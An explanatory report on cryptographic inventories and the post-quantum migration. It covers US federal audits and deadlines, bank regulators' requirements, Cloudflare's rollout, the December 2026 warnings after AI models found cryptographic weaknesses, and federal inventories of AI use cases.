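GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, seven took no position, one disagreed with three of its four recommendations, and the Interior Department did not reply. GAO's audit ended in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since.

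Agencies have had similar trouble with a simpler list. OMB told them to finish an inventory of networked devices, such as building controls and hospital equipment, by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that 15 of 22 civilian agencies had made one and only seven met all the requirements. An agency that can't list its devices has little chance of listing the cryptography inside them. FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that experts at a spring 2026 panel described many agencies as unable to say with confidence what kind of cryptography protected their systems.

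### Executive Order 14412

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026. The White House text gives most of its deadlines as a number of days, and the dates below are calculated from those numbers.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2026 (30 days) | Each agency | Name a migration lead, who reports to the chief information officer |
| 20 September 2026 (90 days) | OMB | Issue guidance requiring agencies to review their inventories and submit migration plans |
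| 19 December 2026 (180 days) | The council that writes federal purchasing rules | Propose a rule making covered contractors meet NIST's standards, including those for PQC, by 31 December 2030 |
| 19 December 2026 (180 days) | NIST | Start a trial migration of some of its own systems, to finish by the end of 2027 |
| 19 March 2027 (270 days) | CISA, with NIST | Publish the minimum elements of a cryptographic bill of materials |
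| 31 December 2030 | Agencies | Use PQC to agree on keys in all high value assets and high-impact systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Agencies | Use PQC for digital signatures in the same systems |

Press accounts give other dates. GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near*, for instance, describes a deadline of 2 January 2030, the date by which an earlier executive order requires agencies to support TLS 1.3. That requirement is connected to the post-quantum migration because TLS 1.3 allows a gradual change. A browser can offer an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key in the same opening message, and a server that supports both combines the two resulting secrets into one, so an attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic.

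The contractor date is less firm than the others because the order does not itself bind contractors. It requires a proposed rule, which will need public comment and a final version before it takes effect. The order also does not define "covered contractors".

A cryptographic bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the cryptography inside a product. It would help with the part of the search that agencies do worst, because the supplier already knows what cryptography it used. The order requires elements that let a computer assess a product's cryptography, but it does not require suppliers to provide the list, so agencies would have to demand it in their contracts.

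Testing capacity could also slow the migration. Independent laboratories check that a product has implemented its cryptography correctly before NIST certifies it, and by 2024 more products were waiting than the programme could handle. The order gives NIST 180 days to speed up the process. It provides no new money and sets no penalties for missing a deadline, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

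### OMB's guidance and who has followed it

OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) is dated 24 June, two days after the order and 88 days before OMB's deadline. But it was late under the 2022 Act, which had required guidance on migration plans within a year of NIST's first PQC standards, published in the summer of 2024.

The guidance goes further than the order in some ways. It adds systems with highly sensitive data to those that must move first, and it prioritizes systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, instead of 2035. A system whose data stops being sensitive in 2032 could be left off the priority list under the old test but now belongs on it. Agencies must also make every system crypto-agile, meaning they can replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding the system.

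Agencies must work through five phases:

1. inventory, risk assessment and planning, in 2026 and 2027
2. pilots and early migrations, in 2027 and 2028
3. key agreement for the priority systems, from 2028 to 2030
4. signatures for the same systems, in 2031
5. everything else, by 2035

The inventory is again the first task, more than three years after the first one was due. OMB now wants tools to update it continuously where possible and to feed a central bill of materials for each agency. OMB also assumes that agencies have already used their inventories to identify the old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, but GAO's findings make that doubtful for many agencies.

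Each agency's plan was due on 22 October 2026. It had to explain how the agency ranked its systems, which tools it used for the inventory, how it would work with suppliers, and what money and staff it needed. The plans also had to align with NIST's transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST's review board approved the final version of that report the day before the plans were due, so agencies must have written them from the earlier draft.

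As of early December, there was no public count of how many agencies had filed plans. Agencies send their plans and the names of their migration leads to OMB and the National Cyber Director. During Y2K, anyone could follow each agency's progress. Secrecy is easier to justify now because a published list of weak systems would help attackers, but a count of the plans received would not reveal any weaknesses.

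The guidance gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, 60 days to set up a working group on updating the systems that check federal employees' identities. GSA held the first meeting on 12 August, within the deadline, with 40 people from 17 agencies (GSA, 2026). In November it reported that it had begun running post-quantum encryption on staff identity cards, according to CyberScoop's *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work* (2026). The cards are a useful trial because they are old technology and almost every agency uses them. Progress on the inventories is less even. Rosa Underwood, a cybersecurity adviser at GSA, told GovCIO Media & Research that agencies ranged from unprepared to partly prepared.

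## Cryptographic inventories asked of banks and other private institutions

Executive Order 14412 sets deadlines for federal agencies and may lead to a rule for their contractors, but it does not tell private banks to list their cryptography. Meghji (2026), in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?*, argues that the hardest deadline facing US banks comes from foreign supervisors and from SWIFT, which runs the network banks use to send each other payment messages. Some of what is asked of private institutions is compulsory, but most is advice.

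### Rules that institutions must follow

The Bank of Israel made one of the most detailed demands. On 7 January 2025 its Supervisor of Banks wrote to the chairs and chief executives of banks and licensed payment firms. The letter, *Banking System Preparedness for Cyber Risks Arising from Quantum Computing Capabilities* (2025), uses the words "you are required" and relies on an existing directive about technology risk. Each bank had a year to submit a plan that its board and management had discussed. CTech's *A quantum computer makes it possible to open everything* called the letter unusual because it made a broad demand about a machine that did not yet exist.

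For stored data, a bank had to record:

- the encryption algorithm and key length
- who owns the information
- which systems and applications use the algorithm
- how long the information must stay encrypted
- how sensitive it is

US agencies must record much the same information, but Israeli banks also had to list the processes and systems that use public-key encryption to exchange data with outsiders, which OMB's form leaves out. They also had to map encrypted information held outside the bank, including any leaked in a past attack. A bank can't re-encrypt stolen files, but it can work out which secrets a quantum computer would expose.

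The plan was due within a year, but the letter set no separate deadline for the mapping, which it told banks to complete as part of complying with the older directive. A bank could therefore send its plan on time without having finished the inventory that the plan depended on.

Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, has given Saudi banks until 31 December 2026 to produce accurate and comprehensive inventories of their cryptography, according to *SAMA Quantum Circular* (Ivezic, 2026). Ivezic warns that banks will miss some cryptography if they rely on interviews with staff.

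The EU's compulsory list is narrower. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of technology suppliers, and a regulation under it requires a register of "all certificates and certificate-storing devices". This second register must cover at least the systems that support critical or important functions, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2024). A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to a name, so that a browser can check it has reached the real bank.

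A certificate shows which signature method a server uses, but not how the server agrees on keys. In TLS 1.3 these are separate steps, so a bank could switch a server to post-quantum key agreement without changing its certificate. The register therefore helps with signatures but does little for key agreement, which is more urgent.

Companies that handle card payments have a broader duty under their contracts with the card industry. Under Requirement 12.3.3 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), they must review their cryptography at least once a year. According to WithPCI's *12.3.3 Cryptographic cipher suites and protocols in use are documented and reviewed*, they must keep an inventory of every cipher suite and protocol in use, with its purpose and location, follow industry news about whether these methods are still sound, and have a written plan for responding to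 expected weaknesses. Keyfactor, which sells certificate management software, notes that the inventory became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

A cipher suite is a named set of methods for protecting a connection. In older versions of TLS, the name usually included the key agreement method, but in TLS 1.3 it covers only the cipher for the data and a hash function. A company could therefore list "TLS 1.3" and its cipher suites, satisfy the standard's literal wording, and never mention the elliptic-curve key agreement that a quantum computer would break. A careful assessor might ask for more, but Xygeni's *PCI DSS 4.0* points out that the standard sets no post-quantum deadline. An assessor therefore can't fault a company for listing RSA throughout its inventory, though they can fault it for having no inventory.

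The requirement has also created a market for compliance services. QryptoCyber's *PCI DSS 4 Requires a Cryptographic Inventory* advertises an external scan as "compliant", a fuller service as "audit resistant" and a third as "audit proof". The "compliant" label seems too generous, because an external scan covers only internet-facing connections, while the requirement applies to all cryptography in use.

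### Guidance and target dates

Most authorities outside the US have published target dates without making them compulsory. *FINMA Quantum Guidance Puts a Mid-2027 Date on Swiss PQC Roadmaps* (Ivezic, 2026) compares several of them. Ivezic's consulting firm, Applied Quantum, advises organisations on quantum threats, so it benefits when clients take the dates seriously.

| Body | Inventory or plan | Most important systems | Full migration |
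|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU coordinated roadmap | National plans by the end of 2026 | 2030 | 2035, where feasible |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group, for finance | – | 2030 to 2032 | 2035 |
| FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor | Roadmap by mid-2027 | Each institution chooses | Each institution chooses |

The British date of 2028 covers both a migration plan and "discovery", which means finding where an organisation uses vulnerable cryptography. On 2 December 2026, British financial regulators urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans for weak cryptography but did not change the migration dates, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). The EU roadmap is addressed to member states, so it affects a company only when its government or supervisor acts on it.

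FINMA's guidance of 9 July 2026 is the most specific about inventories. It recommends that an institution examine every business process, whether it runs the technology itself or buys it as a service. The inventory should cover data in transit and in storage, digital signatures, key management and how users and machines prove their identity, and it should mark every cryptographic method that a quantum computer could break.

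The guidance creates no new law. The Swiss Financial Innovation Desk's *Action Plan to a Quantum Safe Financial Future* had already said that financial firms had no specific legal mandate to be quantum-safe. But FINMA (2026) argues that many institutions need to improve their risk management to keep meeting existing rules, and it plans to give the subject more attention in its supervision. The recommendation therefore carries more weight than ordinary advice, because a bank that ignores it can expect questions from the authority that licenses it.

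FINMA leaves the end dates to each institution's board. This lets small asset managers and large banks choose realistic schedules, but it also lets a board choose a distant date. Ivezic predicts that if the dates cluster in the late 2030s, FINMA will issue a circular with numbers.

FINMA also recommends that institutions demand crypto-agility in every new contract for outsourced software or data services. Ivezic expects this to have the fastest effect, because Swiss institutions buy from a small group of suppliers. If many institutions ask for the same thing, a supplier can make the change once for all its customers.

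### What the surveys measured

FINMA surveyed 60 banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures, such as exchanges, between November 2025 and January 2026. Ivezic summarises the answers, as does the law firm CMS in *FINMA guidance warns Swiss financial institutions should prepare for post-quantum cyber risks*.

| Answer | Share of institutions |
|---|---|
| See high or very high value in a cryptographic inventory | 76% |
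| Expect quantum cyber risks to be relevant to them within seven years | 69% |
| Are talking to software suppliers about the change, or plan to | 60% |
| Have taken a strategic decision at board or executive level | 28% |
| Also have a project under way | 20% |
| Have a specific roadmap | 8% |
| Have neither planned nor carried out any measure | 72% |

Neither summary gives the share of institutions that already had an inventory. Compiling one for the post-quantum migration would count as a measure, which puts a rough ceiling of 28%, or about 17 institutions, on the share that had done so. Others may have a list for another purpose, such as PCI DSS. Institutions were reporting to their own supervisor and had a reason to look prepared, so the survey probably doesn't understate how many had acted.

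About two-thirds of the institutions expected a quantum computer to break a 2,048-bit RSA key within 10 years, but only 8%, about five institutions, had roadmaps. Those roadmaps typically allowed four or five years to protect critical data. Around half of the institutions surveyed planned to write a roadmap in the next one to three years.

Suppose a bank finishes its roadmap in two years and then needs five more to protect its critical data. In Mosca's inequality, *y* (the time migration takes) is then 7 years and *z* (the time until quantum computers can break current encryption) is 10, so the bank is late for any data that must stay secret for more than 3 years. Swiss private banks keep clients' secrets for decades. Five years may also be optimistic. Ivezic cites a study estimating that a full migration takes a large enterprise 12 to 15 years or more. If *y* were 12, the bank would be late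 even for data that needs no lasting secrecy.

Several companies use FINMA's figures to sell products. SafeLogic, a vendor of cryptographic software, concluded from them that most organisations lack a current view of their own cryptography. That may well be true, and the US audits support it, but the 76% figure is the share that values an inventory, not the share that lacks one. DuoKey presents FINMA's recommendations as requirements and invites readers to measure their exposure in two minutes. Ivezic, who sells advice rather than a scanner, says that a financial institution needs six months to a year to produce a usable inventory. Most US agencies still had gaps years after their first deadline, which is closer to Ivezic's estimate.

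Other measurements are less detailed. *Hong Kong banks just starting to prepare for quantum threats* (Ye, 2026) reported in July that the city's banks scored 2.3 out of 10 on a Quantum Preparedness Index, against a target of full preparedness by 2030. If the score is an average, it could mean that every bank has made a small start, or that a quarter of them are nearly ready and the rest have done nothing, and a supervisor would need to respond differently in each case. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, says its members are starting to assess their cryptography but does not say how far they have got.

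### Most web traffic changed by default

Most institutions had no plan, but one important use of cryptography changed without their involvement. Cloudflare is a network company that handles traffic between many websites and their visitors. A visitor's browser connects to Cloudflare, which either sends its own copy of the page or fetches the page from the site owner's computer, called the origin server.

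In October 2022 Cloudflare turned on post-quantum key agreement for every site it served, according to Cloudflare Radar's *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Little traffic could use it until browsers supported it too. Recent versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox support it, as Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* notes, and an Apple update that turned it on by default for iPhones caused sudden jumps in its use in some regions.

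| Date | Share of human or browser traffic to Cloudflare with post-quantum key agreement |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 52% |
| April 2026 | Over 65% |
| September 2026 | About 70% |

The 2025 figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2025), the April figure from Cloudflare (2026), and the September figure from GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026), which takes it from a Cloudflare post of 29 September. Cloudflare sells the service it measures, and its figures cover only its own network. But the network is large, and anyone can easily confirm the underlying change by checking which method their browser used.

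A few companies could do this because TLS 1.3 lets a browser offer both methods at once, so it can still reach a server that supports only the old one. Browser makers can send updates to hundreds of millions of users, and Cloudflare could change its own machines for all its customers at once. Neither these companies nor the banks needed to know where the banks used RSA, and some banks probably never noticed that their visitors' connections had become safer.

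The 70% figure covers only the connection between visitors and Cloudflare. In September, only about 15% of the origin servers behind Cloudflare supported the new method. As GeekRadar explains, the 70% is a share of requests and the 15% is a share of servers, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of visits that lose protection between Cloudflare and the origin server.

Suppose a bank has ten origin servers, and only one supports post-quantum key agreement. If that server handles 90% of requests, only 10% of the bank's servers are ready, but up to 90% of its requests could be protected on the second connection. If it handles 1% of requests, 10% of the servers are still ready, but nearly all the traffic is exposed. The bank needs to know which of its servers are ready and how much traffic each one handles, and neither of Cloudflare's published totals can show that.

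Cloudflare is also working on this second connection. Its *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes a system that probes customers' servers to learn which methods they support, then uses a post-quantum one wherever it can. Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) explains how customers can see which of their connections used a post-quantum method. In effect, the supplier compiles part of the customer's inventory while doing its ordinary work. But if a server doesn't support the new method, somebody at the bank or its hosting company still has to upgrade it.

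### What the defaults leave undone

Certificates and signatures, not post-quantum key agreement, prove who is at the other end of a connection, and most of the post-quantum work on them is still to come. In April 2026 Cloudflare aimed to finish this work by 2029. Its first milestones, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, were post-quantum signatures on connections to origin servers by mid-2026 and a new kind of certificate for visitors' connections by mid-2027. On 3 December Cloudflare (2026) brought the final date forward to 2027, citing research that AI had accelerated.

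Browser defaults have little effect on the cryptography inside a bank. When a customer checks a balance, the bank's web server may pass the request to an account system through software that the bank wrote decades ago. That night the account system may send a file to a clearing house over a private link. The bank may then encrypt a backup with a modern cipher that a quantum computer would not easily break, but protect the cipher's key with RSA. Browser makers cannot update any of these systems, and the bank can change the private link only if the clearing house changes too.

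Equipment that can't run the new methods is even harder to deal with. Help Net Security reports one workaround: carrying the old traffic inside a quantum-safe tunnel, a second, stronger layer of encryption around the whole connection. Before building the tunnel, the institution has to know that the old equipment exists and which route its traffic takes.

Supervisors may be able to learn about a sector's exposure before every institution finishes its inventory. Ivezic (2026) argues in *Sector-Wide Cryptographic Exposure Without CBOMs* that they could count vulnerable cryptography and measure provider concentration across a sector without collecting any firm's cryptographic bill of materials. Cloudflare's daily scans of its customers' servers show that counting from outside is practical for systems a scanner can reach. A bank's old account system and its private link to the clearing house are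 usually out of reach, so a supervisor would still have to ask the bank about those.

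## The December 2026 warning about encryption in use

US authorities demanded inventories of cryptography to prepare for a quantum computer, but they issued their warning of 2 December 2026 because AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The government did not name the methods. Two days before the warning, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had published research on the mathematics behind the post-quantum replacements. The warning and the research concern different methods, though many people took them for a single discovery.

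| Date in 2026 | What happened | Cryptography concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic published an attack on the HAWK signature method | A candidate that nobody had deployed |
| 30 November | Anthropic published its lattice papers, and outside cryptographers published a review | The post-quantum standards |
| 2 December | The NSA issued an advisory, and three US agencies issued a joint statement | Unnamed methods now in use |
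| 3 December | NIST backed its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods | Both |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses | Unnamed methods now in use |

### The July result

HAWK is a digital signature method that had reached the third round of a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signatures. Experts had reviewed it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model improved the best known attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

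The result effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original security, and short keys were much of its appeal.

No product had to change, because HAWK was only a candidate. But another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, independently attacked the same method, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). If two groups with different models can find weaknesses in the same method within months, a company that keeps such a finding secret can't assume that nobody else will make it. Anthropic had already asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world consequences.

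### The published lattice work

NIST's two main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use "structured" lattices, whose internal pattern makes the cryptography more efficient but may also help an attacker.

Anthropic shared its lattice results on 16 November with several researchers who later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of 21 cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on NIST's standards, and that those attacks were already far out of reach. CIRG member Noah Stephens-Davidowitz said the computer would have to be "much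 larger than the observable universe" (Shao, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, 2026).

An attack that is slower than the old ones can still matter if its running time grows more slowly with the size of the key. As an invented example, suppose the old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 10 × (log₂ *n*)².

| Key size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
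|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁶⁴⁰ steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps |

The new attack is useless at size 256 but far better than the old one at 4,096, so longer keys would protect much less than people had expected. CIRG thought that researchers would probably improve the attack soon, but that it was unclear whether the improvements would ever make the standards easier to break at their real sizes.

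Anthropic found no faster attack on lattice methods that would run on ordinary computers. CIRG recommended continuing the migration, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old methods. It also wanted institutions to combine methods based on different mathematics, and NIST to standardise a wider range of them. The non-lattice backup for key agreement is unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

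### The undisclosed weakness

In its 2 December advisory, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to accelerate their move to PQC immediately. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's explanation that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

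The joint statement, which the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA published on the same day as the advisory, was calmer. They wrote that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", but that industry and government should still upgrade quickly. That night Apple, Google, Microsoft and five other technology companies urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also said there was no immediate threat.

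The next day NIST (2026) wrote that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. It also promised a more aggressive timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable methods. Its previous timetable, published 37 days earlier on 27 October, allowed them until 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Federal agencies' migration plans were due five days before the October report, so agencies may already have to revise them.

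Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave the fullest account on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They also said that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. Programmers cannot patch such weaknesses as they would a coding error, so users have to change the method or at least its key size.

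Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Two days before, Cloudflare had brought its date forward to 2027. These decisions are better evidence than the companies' public statements of how seriously they take the problem, because migrating in months is expensive. Both AI companies are unusually attractive targets, so their timetable may not suit a small insurer.

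### What outsiders inferred

On 6 December, CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had said which methods were affected, or whether the findings weaken them slightly or break them completely. Several experts tried to work out these details from the advisory.

The most detailed inference comes from *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* by Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library. He concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which protect most connections that have not yet moved to PQC, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look particularly for methods it had not approved, which include those curves. As temporary measures, it accepted a larger curve and 3,072-bit RSA. Valsorda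 also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody had announced the progress in quantum hardware that would make a quantum attack urgent.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. As Matishak and Martin pointed out, the NSA did not say that the listed methods were broken, and it had approved none of them for national security systems, so it could have published the same list in an ordinary year. The exceptions are more informative because, by Valsorda's reading, the NSA would tolerate 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems, even though that is below its usual minimum, and offered no such exception for a 256-bit curve used alone.

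Steve Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew a similar conclusion about elliptic curves in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and inferred from the NSA's acceptance of RSA that AI had made no progress on factoring. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which was among those briefed, at first advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He later told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him a common 256-bit curve was "broken", but cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are impractical to carry out.

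These are all inferences or second-hand reports, and which one an institution accepts affects how much work it has. A company can leave its RSA systems until later if Valsorda is right, but not if Prince's first advice was right.

### What a finished inventory was worth that week

Take an imaginary insurer with 500 systems whose inventory gives the method, key length and supplier for each. On 2 December its staff could have searched for 256-bit elliptic curves used for key agreement. Suppose they found 210 systems:

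- 150 web servers whose software already supports a post-quantum method, so staff could test the new setting on a few and then change the rest
- 45 products that need an update from a supplier, whom the insurer could call that day
- 15 old devices that can't change, which the insurer would have to isolate, monitor or replace

The insurer could then rank the 210 by how long their data must stay secret, starting with medical claims. If the government later announced that RSA was affected too, the insurer could run a second search. An inventory that only marked each system as "quantum-vulnerable" would not have distinguished RSA from elliptic curves, so staff would have had to open every entry.

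An insurer without an inventory would have had to start with the first of the NSA's six steps, making one. The remaining steps include dropping weak options from encrypted connections, setting up new certificate authorities, reissuing certificates and re-signing software, and updating firmware. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) estimates that the whole list takes months to years, partly because some steps must follow others. For example, an institution can't issue new certificates until it has set up the new authority.

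Such an insurer could still have updated its browsers and web servers in December and asked its cloud provider about post-quantum support, as Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advised. But it would not have known what remained exposed. Most large federal agencies were probably somewhere between the two insurers, since GAO had found gaps in most of their inventories.

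The warning also changes *z* in Mosca's inequality. If an ordinary computer can break the old cryptography before a quantum computer can, *z* becomes the time until that attack is practical. A hospital group with 2 years to spare when *z* was 12 years would be 5 years late if *z* were 5 years. Nobody outside the companies and the government can estimate the new *z*, and people inside them may not be able to either.

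Signatures would also become urgent, although US planners had given them a later deadline. Valsorda now thinks work on replacing them should begin immediately, and replacing them is harder than replacing key agreement. If a phone accepts updates signed with either a new method or an old one, an attacker who can forge old signatures can still get a false update accepted. The phone is safe only when it rejects every vulnerable signature. OMB's rule that agencies must list the methods a system can still fall back on therefore matters for signatures too.

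### Lists by threat and lists by method

OMB's 2022 inventory covered only cryptography vulnerable to one threat, quantum computers. Such a list happens to cover the December warning because the remedy is PQC, which replaces the methods on the list.

A list of quantum-vulnerable systems would help less with other discoveries. An agency might delete a system from the list once the system had moved to ML-KEM. If somebody later found a practical attack on ML-KEM, the agency would have to search from scratch for the systems that used it, and ML-KEM might be in almost every system by then.

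| Later discovery | List of quantum-vulnerable methods | List of all cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves are weak | Finds the affected systems | Finds the affected systems |
| RSA is weak | Finds the affected systems | Finds the affected systems |
| ML-KEM or ML-DSA is weak | Misses every system that has migrated | Finds the affected systems |
| A cipher for bulk data is weak | Misses them all | Finds the affected systems |

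The lattice papers are a reason to plan for the scenario in the third row, though they don't make it likely. The scenario in the last row is less likely still. Anthropic's July work included a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, but the attack does not affect the full cipher.

The argument against listing everything is that it takes too much work. Agencies had trouble finishing the narrow list, and a wider one in 2022 might have left them with less information about the systems that mattered most. But an agency can avoid much of the extra work by widening the list as it migrates. Staff who switch a server to ML-KEM already know which server it is and what they installed, so they only have to update its entry instead of deleting it. Discovery tools could add many of the ciphers, because the exchange that opens an encrypted connection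 includes the choice of cipher.

A full list would still only locate the problem. How quickly an institution can then replace a weak method depends on its crypto-agility.

### The fear of a rushed upgrade

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worried more about the response than the weakness. He feared a rushed Y2K-style upgrade, "without Y2K's years of planning and testing", which would cost more and could take down important systems. He blamed the secrecy, because NIST had named no algorithms and its expression of confidence appeared to cover only the published lattice work. As he understood it, experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet, so everyone else was relying on hints.

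Conflicting warnings rattled markets that week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Hours after the advisory, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure address types. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, though the owners may have had reasons unrelated to the advisory.

Others urged calm. Soghoian reported that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Horne recommended a "measured approach" for most users. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly. The R Street Institute distinguished "immediately begin" from "immediately finish" and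 expected outages at institutions that tried to finish immediately.

These people mostly agree with Soghoian that rushing is dangerous, but they differ on whether institutions can stay calm without knowing what is wrong. During Y2K, everyone knew the fault and the date, so a bank could work out what to test and by when. In December 2026, the government knew which methods were weak, but the institutions that had to replace them did not.

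Soghoian's fear is well founded for certificates, firmware and old internal systems. Changing these requires the kind of testing that took half or more of the effort in Y2K, and hasty Y2K repairs did cause failures. The fear is less justified for web connections, because browser makers and Cloudflare had already moved most of that traffic to post-quantum key agreement without most institutions noticing. The planning also did not have to start in December. Federal agencies had been under orders since 2022 to list their vulnerable systems, and those that had done so properly could move fast without skipping tests.

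Some of the delay is outside agencies' control. By September, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the certification that federal buyers require, according to R Street. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Agencies in a hurry will therefore have few suppliers to choose from.

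## AI inventories and supplier registers already required

Several authorities already require institutions to list their AI systems or technology suppliers. The US government wanted to know how its agencies use AI, California's legislature wanted to know where software influences important decisions about people, and the EU wanted to know which technology companies its banks and insurers rely on. Only the EU was mainly concerned with supplier failure, and none of the three considered AI agents.

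### The federal count of AI uses

An executive order of December 2020 and a later act of Congress require most US agencies to list their AI "use cases" every year. A use case is a purpose for which an agency uses AI, such as analysing drone photographs, so one product can appear several times.

The list for 2025 has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 105% more than the 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the growth at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 total. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 uses for 2024, and 3,611 is 69% above that. The lower 2024 total is probably an early count that missed some late entries. By either count, some of the growth may come from better reporting rather than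 more AI use.

About half the entries describe AI that was not in use. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rest were in development, on order, or dropped during the year, in which case the agency had to list them one last time.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 items for agencies to report about an ordinary use of AI, though not all apply to every entry. They include the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage of development, whether it involves personal information, and the vendor's name. The guidance adds nine items for deployed uses that the agency judges high-impact, which broadly means that they significantly affect people's rights or safety. One is whether the system has "an appropriate fail-safe".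 The agency picks its answer from a menu, so it need not describe the fail-safe or say whether anyone has tested it.

The entry names the company that sold a product but not the developer whose model the product runs on. If a developer withdrew a model, OMB could not use the inventory to find the affected offices, and it would not know how long their work could wait.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 everyday uses of AI collectively, because it considers listing every instance of AI in off-the-shelf software impracticable. An agency certifies once that it uses AI to schedule meetings or summarise reports, however many offices do so. But the 20 uses include generating code and managing the security controls of information systems. AI that does either can change how other systems behave, and it may appear as a single line in the inventory unless the agency judges it high-impact.

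Agencies fill in the inventory themselves, and OMB reviews what they send. GAO checked an earlier round in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Twenty of 23 agencies had reported a total of about 1,200 uses, of which about 200 were in operation. Five agencies had given complete information on every use. The other 15 had left out required data or got some of it wrong, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. The Department of Homeland Security responded by sending GAO its next inventory, which still had gaps.

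GAO compared the entries with federal guidance, which shows whether the entries are complete but not how many AI uses have no entry. Brookings reports that some offices are unsure what to report, and that the inventories leave out AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Some agencies also give their entries no unique identifier, so it is hard to tell whether a system on this year's list was on last year's.

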